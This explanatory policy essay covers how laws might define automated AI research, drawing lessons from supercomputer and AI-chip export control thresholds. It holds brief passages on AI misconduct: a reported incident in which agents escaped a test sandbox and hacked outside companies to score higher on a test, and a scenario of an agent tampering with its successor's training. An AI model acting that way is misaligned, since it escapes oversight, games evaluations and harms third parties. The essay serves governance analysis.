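# Writing Legal Definitions for AI Systems That Automate AI Research

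## What is automated AI research, and what would a law about it have to define?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. The term covers everything from a programming assistant that finishes a researcher's line of code to a team of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that plans and runs a whole research project. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, already use their own systems this way, and several aim to automate the research completely. A legislature that wants to regulate the practice has to specify which systems, activities or effects it means, because the word "automated" does little to narrow them down.

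### The work, and how much of it AI does

AI research runs in a cycle. A researcher picks an experiment, such as testing whether a model learns mathematics better if it sees easy problems before hard ones. Somebody writes the code that sorts the problems and feeds them to the model. The training run then occupies a cluster of chips for hours or weeks, and somebody watches it because runs crash and hardware fails. Afterwards the team reads the results, works out whether a higher score came from the new ordering or from luck, and decides whether to try a larger run, a variation or a different idea next.

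*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts these tasks roughly by job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor runs and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work much more finely, listing more than sixty tasks in six categories.

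AI can take part in any of these tasks to three degrees, which correspond to ratings 2, 4 and 5 on the scale that Epoch AI uses. It assists (2) when a person leads the work and reviews all of it. It leads under human review (4) when it completes most of a task from a general request and a person corrects and approves the output. It works without review (5) when nobody routinely checks the output before the company relies on it. The scale starts at 0, for tasks where AI adds nothing, and a rating of 3 covers AI that does large parts of a task under close direction.

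Researchers have not agreed on what it means for AI to "lead" research. On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" means that a human still approves the result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a study of automated science with its own five-level scale, calls research "AI-led" only when the system no longer needs routine step-by-step human verification. A statute that used the phrase "AI-led research" without defining it would let a company choose whichever meaning suited it.

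A single grade for a whole company would also mislead. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the developers of a model for mathematics and web search rated their own workflow and found that the grade varied by task, with more room for autonomy in operations than in design. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an experiment that was also uneven. Anthropic asked Claude-based agents to work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent and designed every experiment themselves. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to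 production-scale models.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, separates three things a company can delegate to AI: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. A company could delegate nearly all the work while its executives still authorize each large training run. It could also keep human approvers who no longer read what they approve.

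### Recursive self-improvement and its two risks

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic uses the term narrowly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and does not think AI has reached that point. OpenAI says a form of it could occur "even while people remain involved", in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote. A law about recursive self-improvement would apply to nobody today under the narrow meaning, but might already apply to every leading developer under the looser one.

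How fast the loop could turn depends on which steps remain slow. Suppose AI finishes a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The whole process then runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if AI does half the work, ten times if it does 90 percent, and twenty times if it does 95 percent. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one slow component limits a system. Steps that resist automation cap the acceleration, meaning how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI does some of the research. But each further step a company automates adds more speed than the previous one did, so competitors have a growing reason to remove the people who remain. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

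That pressure connects two separate ways automated research could cause harm. First, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner. If models that can find software vulnerabilities or help design a virus improve every week, people building defenses have less time between advances. Second, people could oversee less of the work. They might miss a flaw in how a new model was trained, or an agent pursuing aims its developers never intended could tamper with the training or testing of its successor.

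A company might automate its research and lose track of how its models are made, yet progress no faster than before. It might also speed up a great deal with people closely involved throughout. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore set two thresholds, one for agents that automate most internal research and one for agents that can dramatically accelerate progress toward catastrophic capabilities, and noted that the two need not coincide. A law with a single definition would have to choose one of these or risk describing both poorly.

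### What has evidence behind it

Companies' own records, outside benchmarks and researchers' accounts all support the claim that AI does a large and growing share of the research, especially the engineering. There is less evidence about its judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked various models for the next step. An AI judge that was shown how each session ended preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

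In the summer of 2026, it was unclear whether automation had sped up AI progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, reported in August that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that internal AI systems were likely contributing. This finding makes it hard to argue that nothing has changed, but it covers only one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the decisive evidence.

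Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether the speed-up will feed on itself. Some expected AI to overcome each bottleneck soon after meeting it. Others thought the loop could fizzle because each gain in capability would contribute too little to the next, or that researchers would keep discovering new kinds of work that only people could do. New data may not settle the dispute, because each camp can explain away contrary results. For example, when AI fails at a task, one observer might see a lasting barrier where another sees a fault in the software tools.

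The evidence on oversight is also mixed. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01 percent of what internal agents do, with automated monitors covering most of the rest. Loss of control has happened on a small scale. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is still an inference that a misaligned agent would pass its faults on to its successors and that those faults would compound, but it is plausible enough to plan for.

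### The July 2026 letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the software developer Simon Willison cited a count of 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

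The request doesn't define automated AI development or explain what pacing would involve. IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims and that the request could cover many policies, from limits on research above a certain speed to limits on work toward particular capabilities. Anthropic had said a month earlier that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Members of Congress have proposed bills on the same subject, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, and their drafters had to supply definitions and details that the letter omitted.

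### What a legal definition does

For comparison, traffic law is meant to prevent crashes, and it uses three kinds of definitions. The definition of "motor vehicle" is a coverage definition, which determines who has to obey. A flashing light outside a school is a trigger, which brings a lower speed limit into force. "Driving faster than 55 miles per hour" describes forbidden conduct.

A law on automated AI research could use definitions in the same ways. It might cover any company that has trained a model above a certain size, require a report once AI leads most of that company's research, and forbid AI systems from starting a large training run without a person's approval. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a similar prohibition, under which no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out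 that nobody has made clear what counts as meaningful approval.

A definition that works for one purpose may not work for another. Toner and colleagues define AI research automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development, including its use to design better chips. That breadth is sensible for a workshop whose participants want to miss nothing, but a prohibition with the same scope would stop AI researchers from using code completion.

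Speed is also a proxy, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about. The speed limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it prohibits conduct lawmakers did not want to stop, such as driving at 60 on an empty, dry highway, which endangers hardly anyone. It is also under-inclusive, because a tired driver going 50 in fog obeys it and may still kill someone. The usual proxy in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A law that uses it can cover a large model that does no AI research and miss a small one that does a lot.

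Legislators could drop the numerical speed limit and require people to drive at a reasonable speed. Lawyers call the numerical limit a bright-line rule and the duty to be reasonable a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. A rule's content is set before people act, while a court or agency decides a standard's content afterwards, when it judges what they did. Rules generally take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because each driver has to guess what a judge would consider reasonable and each judge has to work it out.

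A rule only has to be written once, so rules are most useful when many people do the same thing many times, as drivers do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a regulator could judge each of them individually, so the case for standards is stronger here than in traffic law. The argument for a rule is timing, because a judgment about whether a company took reasonable care comes too late if its model has already escaped or a foreign government has already stolen it.

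Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how much detail to include. A speed rule, for example, can set lower limits for trucks, rain and school hours. It then catches fewer harmless drivers and misses fewer dangerous ones, but takes more work to write, enforce and learn. Legislators who find a compute threshold too crude can therefore add conditions to it before giving up on rules.

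### Three tests for a definition

One test of a legal definition is whether an outsider can check if it has been met, as a police officer with a radar gun can check a car's speed without the driver's cooperation. Clymer and colleagues say a company has crossed their research-automation threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. An inspector can't observe either loss, because the company hasn't given up its agents or laid off those staff. On this test, they were right to describe the threshold as a communication tool and expressly not as a trigger for action.

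A firm may be able to avoid meeting a legal definition without reducing the risk. For example, if a legal duty began when AI agents merged most of a company's code without human approval, the company could pay someone to click "accept" on every change. Its records would then show that a human had approved every change, even though nobody understood the code any better.

A legal definition should still pick out the right things in three years. A traffic law that defined motorcycles by cylinder volume would miss electric ones, which have no cylinders and go just as fast. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar weakness in its list of tasks. Future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, and a list based on today's workflows would miss them. A definition can also fail by covering everyone. At the start of 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of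 the code that Anthropic merged, and a trigger set at half would have seemed far off. By May 2026, the share was above 80 percent.

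## How did export controls define a powerful computer, and why did the number go stale?

Between 1992 and 2006, the US government used a single number to decide which computers were too powerful to sell freely abroad. Exporters calculated a computer's speed with an official formula. If the result was above a limit, they needed a Commerce Department license to ship the computer to certain countries. The limit rose from 195 in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. By then, government and industry experts agreed that the formula no longer worked. Laws that define AI models by training compute also rely on a numerical limit.

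The definition became outdated in three ways, and each needed a different fix. Chips became faster, so the number was soon too low. Computer designs changed, so the formula ranked machines wrongly. Buyers also learned to link cheap computers together, so the speed of any one machine was a weaker measure of how much computing power its owner had.

The controls grew out of Cold War restrictions on technology sales to the Soviet bloc, which CoCom, a committee of Western allies, had imposed since 1949. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes the early controls as fairly simple because only a few supercomputers existed. The Commerce Department's limit was 195 in 1992 and 1,500 from 1994.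 CoCom dissolved that year. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is a looser forum whose members agree on control levels but make their own licensing decisions.

### What the number measured

The formula produced a figure called composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It was theoretical because the manufacturer calculated it from the design without running any program, and composite because it combined all the processors in a machine, with a discount for each one after the first.

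Manufacturers' estimates show how the discount worked. They appear in *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A 750-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon processor had an estimated rating of 1,750 MTOPS, and each additional processor in the same computer added about 1,500. A computer with eight of them would therefore rate 1,750 + (7 × 1,500), or about 12,250 MTOPS.

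Regulators told exporters to ignore almost everything about a machine except its MTOPS rating. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that ran the controls, gave an example in its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). A graphics workstation was rated at 5,000 MTOPS and contained an accelerator that could draw 10 million three-dimensional vectors a second. A civilian customer in India could buy it without a license because 5,000 was below the limit and the accelerator did not count.

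This simplicity had advantages. A company could tell before a sale whether it needed a license, and an official could check the arithmetic without seeing the computer. The government could also use one scale to set different limits for different countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that supporters valued a classification that applied to every type of computer, and that some thought an imperfect benchmark was better than none.

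In January 1996 the bureau sorted every country into four tiers by risk. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners in tier 1 could buy any computer without a license. Tier 2, which included South Korea, Poland and much of Latin America, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a limit of 7,000 for civilian customers and 2,000 for military customers and weapons programs. The government refused nearly all sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

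The number was therefore never the only test. For tier 3, an exporter also had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) notes that this was especially hard in China, and that sometimes only the US government had the necessary information. After the 1996 change, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine.

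### The number aged

The table tracks the limits for tier 3, the subject of most of the debate. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department could then demand a license application if another agency objected. The 7,000 MTOPS limit was already in force.

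| Date | Tier 3 level | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (civilian), 2,000 (military) | The bureau creates the country tiers |
| November 1997 | 2,000 MTOPS (advance notice) | Congress adds a notice requirement |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (civilian) | The military limit rises to 6,500 in January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian) | The president announces a further rise |
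| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | One limit replaces the civilian and military pair |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | The bureau merges tier 2 into tier 1 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Last limit in MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New formula |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold from January 1996 to March 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. But it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, although officials had designed that limit to last 18 to 24 months. From July 1999 it doubled about every eight months.

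Individual processors improved much more slowly than that. Officials were tracking the largest computer they thought an ordinary business would soon be able to buy, and had in effect tied each limit to a specific upcoming product. The 12,300 limit of 1999 was just above the eight-processor Xeon computer, rated at 12,250 MTOPS, and the military limit of 6,500 was just above the four-processor version, rated at 6,250. The 190,000 limit of 2002 matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, each rated at about 6,500. Between the 12,300 and 190,000 limits, the chip became 3.7 times as fast and the number of chips quadrupled, which together account for the 15-fold rise.

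Congress's figure became outdated because it stayed fixed while computers got faster. Less than two years after the act passed, AMD was selling a single processor, the Athlon, rated at 2,130 MTOPS. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have exceeded even the 1996 limit for civilian buyers.

The increases in the table can be read as the system working as intended, because officials had always meant to raise the limit. They said so in 1996, and in 1999 they promised a review every six months. A limit meant to separate rare computers from common ones has to rise as fast computers become common, or it ends up regulating office equipment. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them required a license. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License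 Exception CTP* (2000), which raised the limit to 28,000, argued that wide commercial availability made this "a realistic and enforceable control level".

Keeping the numbers current was still harder than the schedule suggests. When the United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2002), the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000. The bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, did not raise the agreed international level to 190,000 in its own regulations until December 2003, according to its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Officials never updated some figures. One section on license processing still had a cutoff of 500 MTOPS in 2006 because they had overlooked it in every round of increases.

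The more serious objection is that officials raised the limit without checking what they were releasing. The 1998 act required the president to justify each increase to Congress by addressing whether other countries could already get such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect US security. GAO auditors repeatedly reviewed the justifications and found that the administration relied on foreign availability and neglected the military uses and their effect on security.

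Even the claims about availability were weak. The 1996 limits rested largely on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be "uncontrollable". GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind that conclusion. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when, according to the same study, anything below 4,000 or 5,000 was already beyond control. The case for 190,000 was an industry claim, which the Commerce Department accepted without checking, that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys made one (*Export Controls*, 2002).

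The other two parts of the justification were less thorough. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the president's report on the increase to 28,000 covered 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to that speed. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the US military's computing requirements, yet the justification did not discuss what China or Russia might do with them. The Energy Department had shown that such an assessment was possible. In June 1998, two and a half years after the tiers took effect, it concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear program more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests.

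The White House argued in 1999 that no speed was low enough to rule out significant military use. History supports this. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. If every computer has military uses, officials cannot set the limit by listing those uses.

But if that answer is right, speed was a poor proxy for danger. The limit marked which computers the government thought it could still withhold, and a computer just below it could be as useful to a weapons designer as one just above. An AI law could have the same weakness if its threshold rose automatically with the frontier. It would keep covering a manageable number of companies, but somebody would still have to find out whether the models it stopped covering were safe to exempt.

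### The metric aged

Raising the limit could not fix flaws in the rating itself. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO in 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid basis for licensing. The rating depended almost entirely on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. It did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or how well the parts of the machine were connected. Specialists at a December 1997 meeting had already found that the performance of delivered computers differed from their ratings by a factor of two. Two equally capable computers could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit.

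The formula also rated the wrong machines too highly. It counted arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers, which ordinary PC chips had started doing in large quantities to handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), this overstated the scientific ability of such computers by as much as a factor of two. The formula arguably understated the ability of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once and which the government considered more important for national security. An off-the-shelf system could therefore get the same rating as a specialized machine that officials wanted much more to control.

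Finding a replacement took years, partly because the alternatives had problems. Regulators could have counted processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They could have used Linpack, a standard speed test, but the score depended on the operating system, and some industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any benchmark. Other experts suggested requiring licenses for any computer fast enough to rank among the 500 most powerful in the world. That limit would have updated automatically and relied on a public test. An index based on sales would also have updated automatically, but one official objected that such an index had nothing to do with national security.

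The law also made the metric hard to replace, because the 1998 act referred to composite theoretical performance by name. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that it needed a change in the statute to replace it. In the end the bureau replaced the metric by regulation in April 2006, after the Wassenaar members had agreed on a new formula and the president had sent Congress a report.

The new measure is called adjusted peak performance. It counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, the high-precision arithmetic of scientific simulation, and gives vector processors three times the weight of others:

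APP = (0.9 × *V*) + (0.3 × *N*)

*V* is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors and *N* is that of its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and exporting a computer above 0.75 WT to tier 3 required a license.

Suppose a company wants to sell two computers to a customer in China. One is a vector supercomputer with a peak speed of 1 trillion operations per second. It scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 WT and needs a license. The other is built from ordinary processors and has a peak speed of 2 trillion, but it scores only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 WT and doesn't need one. A vector machine reaches the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while an ordinary one reaches it at 2.5 trillion.

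This formula was easier to calculate than the old one, and low-precision arithmetic no longer raised a machine's score. It also directed the controls at the specialized machines the government cared about most. But its weights were based on the computers of the time. The bureau called 0.3 "a rough approximation" of how ordinary processors compared with vector ones over a range of applications, so a change in chip design could make that weight wrong too. The bureau also chose to leave out low-precision arithmetic, so the formula would not measure a computer's capacity for any dangerous use that relied on it.

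Officials adopted a better metric but did not document their choice of limit any better. *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other levels they considered. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a license. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast, and had too many military uses, for the full analysis the law required.

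### The controlled unit stopped matching the capability

Both formulas rated one computer at a time. By the late 1990s, a laboratory could also get a great deal of computing power by clustering, or linking many ordinary computers with a network and software that divides a problem among them. In May 1999 a Commerce Department advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the limit the government set the following year.

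Buyers could assemble a powerful computer from parts without any single purchase breaking the rules. Exporters could sell processors rated up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian customers in China and Russia, and the government did not generally control the other main parts of four- and eight-processor computers. A research center in India, a tier 3 country, had a working cluster. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

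Upgrades raised a similar problem. A company could ship a computer with one processor and three empty slots, and the customer could fill them later. Regulators prohibited exporters from knowingly supplying parts that would take a computer past the limit, but a customer could buy the chips from someone else. Some experts proposed rating each computer as if every slot were full. That would have dealt with the empty slots, but customers could still have connected several complete machines into a cluster after delivery. It is unclear how often anyone used the upgrade loophole. When GAO asked agencies in 1998 for cases in which countries of concern had illegally boosted an exported computer's performance, the agencies could not provide any.

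Agencies disagreed about how much clusters mattered. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The State Department argued in 2002 that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory, said that the skills to build a cluster existed worldwide, including in China and India, but that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

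A cluster does well on work that splits into independent pieces and badly on work whose pieces must constantly exchange data, because the network between its computers is slow. This helps reconcile two findings by the auditors that seem to conflict. They wrote in 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective, and in 2002 that a higher limit would give countries machines they had struggled to build themselves. Both can be true if a cluster is a partial substitute for a controlled machine. The controls could then still slow a foreign weapons program and make its work harder, but they could not cap its computing power.

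Officials responded to clusters mainly by raising the limit. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) lists clustering among the reasons for raising it to 85,000 MTOPS. Five years later, the bureau set the 0.75 WT limit partly because Chinese clusters already ranked among the world's fastest computers. Raising the limit made the rules more consistent, since buyers could match a forbidden machine with a room full of PCs, but it did nothing to control the clusters themselves. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had concluded in 2001 that neither MTOPS nor any other parameter could measure such systems adequately, and recommended abandoning the controls.

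To cover clusters, the government would have had to count all the computing power one buyer assembled from separate purchases, which is much harder to observe than a machine's specifications at the time of sale. Legislators face a similar choice about what to count when they define automated AI research. If they set a limit for each model, a company could stay below it and still automate its research with many smaller models working together.

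## What happened when export controls defined AI chips by technical parameters?

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales to China of the chips that developers use to train AI models. Its 2006 formula for computers was still in force, with a limit that had risen from 0.75 to 29 weighted teraflops, but the formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, and AI models mostly use low-precision arithmetic. The bureau therefore wrote a new definition for individual chips. Within about a month Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, announced a version for Chinese customers that fell just outside the definition. The bureau rewrote the definition a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip that fell outside the new one.

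### Speed and a transfer rate

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. The first was speed. Exporters multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, and the chip met the condition if the result was 4,800 or more. A chip could reach that with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Chips usually process numbers half as long about twice as fast, so the result is about the same for either length.

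The other condition was a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting memory chips. Slow connections limit the training of large models because thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Gaming chips rarely need such a fast connection, so the condition also kept most consumer products out of the controls.

The bureau anticipated some ways around these numbers. It covered chips that were "programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid the controls by putting a software lock on a full-speed chip. It also held manufacturers to the highest speed they claimed in a manual or brochure.

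Nvidia's A100, on sale since 2020, narrowly met both conditions. According to Nvidia's published specifications, it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second. The limit was just low enough to cover the A100, whereas in 1999 officials had set limits just above a specific Intel server in order to release it from controls.

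In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It then cut the transfer rate of its newer and much faster H100 from 900 to 400 and sold the result as the H800. Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed for AI work, and Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the limit.

Nvidia had complied with the rule as written. The bureau had joined the rule's two conditions with "and", so the controls applied only to chips that met both. Nvidia could therefore avoid them by designing a chip that failed whichever condition mattered less to its customers.

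### Processing performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route in October 2023. It announced in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it had removed the transfer rate as a parameter. The revised definition in the full rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), contains no transfer rate, but in one reply to a commenter in the same document, the bureau wrote that it "retains this parameter".

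The bureau also revised the measure of speed. One commenter had pointed out that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Another asked whether the word covered any kind of data processing, including what a network router does. The bureau agreed that exporters could calculate the figure in more than one way and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP). TPP is still speed multiplied by bit length, but the speed is based on a specified calculation, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, which counts as two operations.

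With the transfer rate gone, a manufacturer could have avoided the 4,800 limit by making smaller chips. Suppose it had a chip of 800 square millimeters with a TPP of 8,000. It could divide the design into four chips of 200 square millimeters, each with a TPP of 2,000, far below the limit. A customer who bought four would have the original chip's performance. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The large chip has a density of 8,000 / 800 = 10, and each small one has a density of 2,000 / 200 = 10, so dividing the design does not lower the density.

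For data-center chips, the new rule had two levels:

- **License required:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Advance notice to the bureau:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The government then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license after all.

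The table applies both rules to five Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds and a chip area of 826 square millimeters for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others. The transfer rates are for Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection. The 2022 rule also counted slower connections, but including them does not change any result.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
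|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License | License |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | License |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | License | License |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Free | License |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

Officials intended these limits to stay fixed, unlike the MTOPS limits, which had risen with the market. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had rejected the older "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, and wanted as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit suits that aim, because a chip that could train a dangerous model in 2022 can still train one in 2026. But a fixed limit also covers more ordinary products each year. The bureau therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers.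 Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so it did not qualify. Nvidia soon released a slower version for China with a TPP of about 4,700.

### The H20 and the missing parameter

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 at which the first notice test begins. The second notice test begins at a TPP of 1,600 but only covers chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's density is 2.9. Nvidia could therefore sell it to most civilian customers in China without a license or advance notice. Two smaller chips for the same market also fall just short of the second test. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, below the 3.2 limit, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, below the 1,600 limit.

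The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it reads data from its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth. The 2022 definition excluded memory from its transfer rate, and the 2023 definition did not measure any bandwidth.

That omission matters because training a model and running one put different demands on a chip. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, but it does little arithmetic on each number. An H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can do this at most 57 times a second, and an H100 about 48 times. In training, the chip uses each number it reads in many calculations, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit and the H100 can be up to 6.7 times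 as fast. The chip also reuses the numbers when it serves many users at once, which reduces the H20's advantage and can reverse it.

The bureau had written both definitions mainly to restrict training. From late 2024, developers got better results by letting models reason at length before they answered, which raised the share of computing power that went to running models. Automated AI research raises that share further, because every AI agent is a running model. A definition based on training speed would be a poor measure of how useful the H20 is to a company running many AI research agents.

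The bureau had called the density limit a way to "preempt future workarounds", and it did stop the one the bureau had in mind, which was dividing a large chip into small ones. But once a government publishes a numeric limit, engineers can treat it as a specification and look for the most useful product that stays below it. They have an advantage over the regulator because they know which features their customers value and can keep any that the rule does not count. This will matter for IFP's proposal that government "pacing" of automated research begin by setting thresholds for the activities most likely to pose severe risks, because developers would plan their research around any threshold they could read in advance.

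### Whether the weaker chips still imposed a cost

A chip redesigned to fit a limit is usually worse than the original, so the controls could have slowed Chinese developers even while Nvidia kept selling to them. The evidence from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is mixed. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.8 million chip-hours, and that the model performed about as well as leading American ones. The H800's lower transfer rate had not prevented DeepSeek from training a competitive model.

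DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slower connection. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and avoided a common way of splitting a model across chips because the slower connection made it inefficient. They would have needed to do some of this work on unrestricted chips too, since the connections between servers are slow in any cluster. DeepSeek could also keep using the techniques it developed, so the burden may have fallen mostly on the first company to solve the problem.

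The H20's disadvantage in training is harder to overcome through engineering. A company needs nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, along with the servers, networking and electricity to run them. Even so, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Those sales suggest that Chinese customers found the chip well worth buying, but not that they would have chosen it over an H100.

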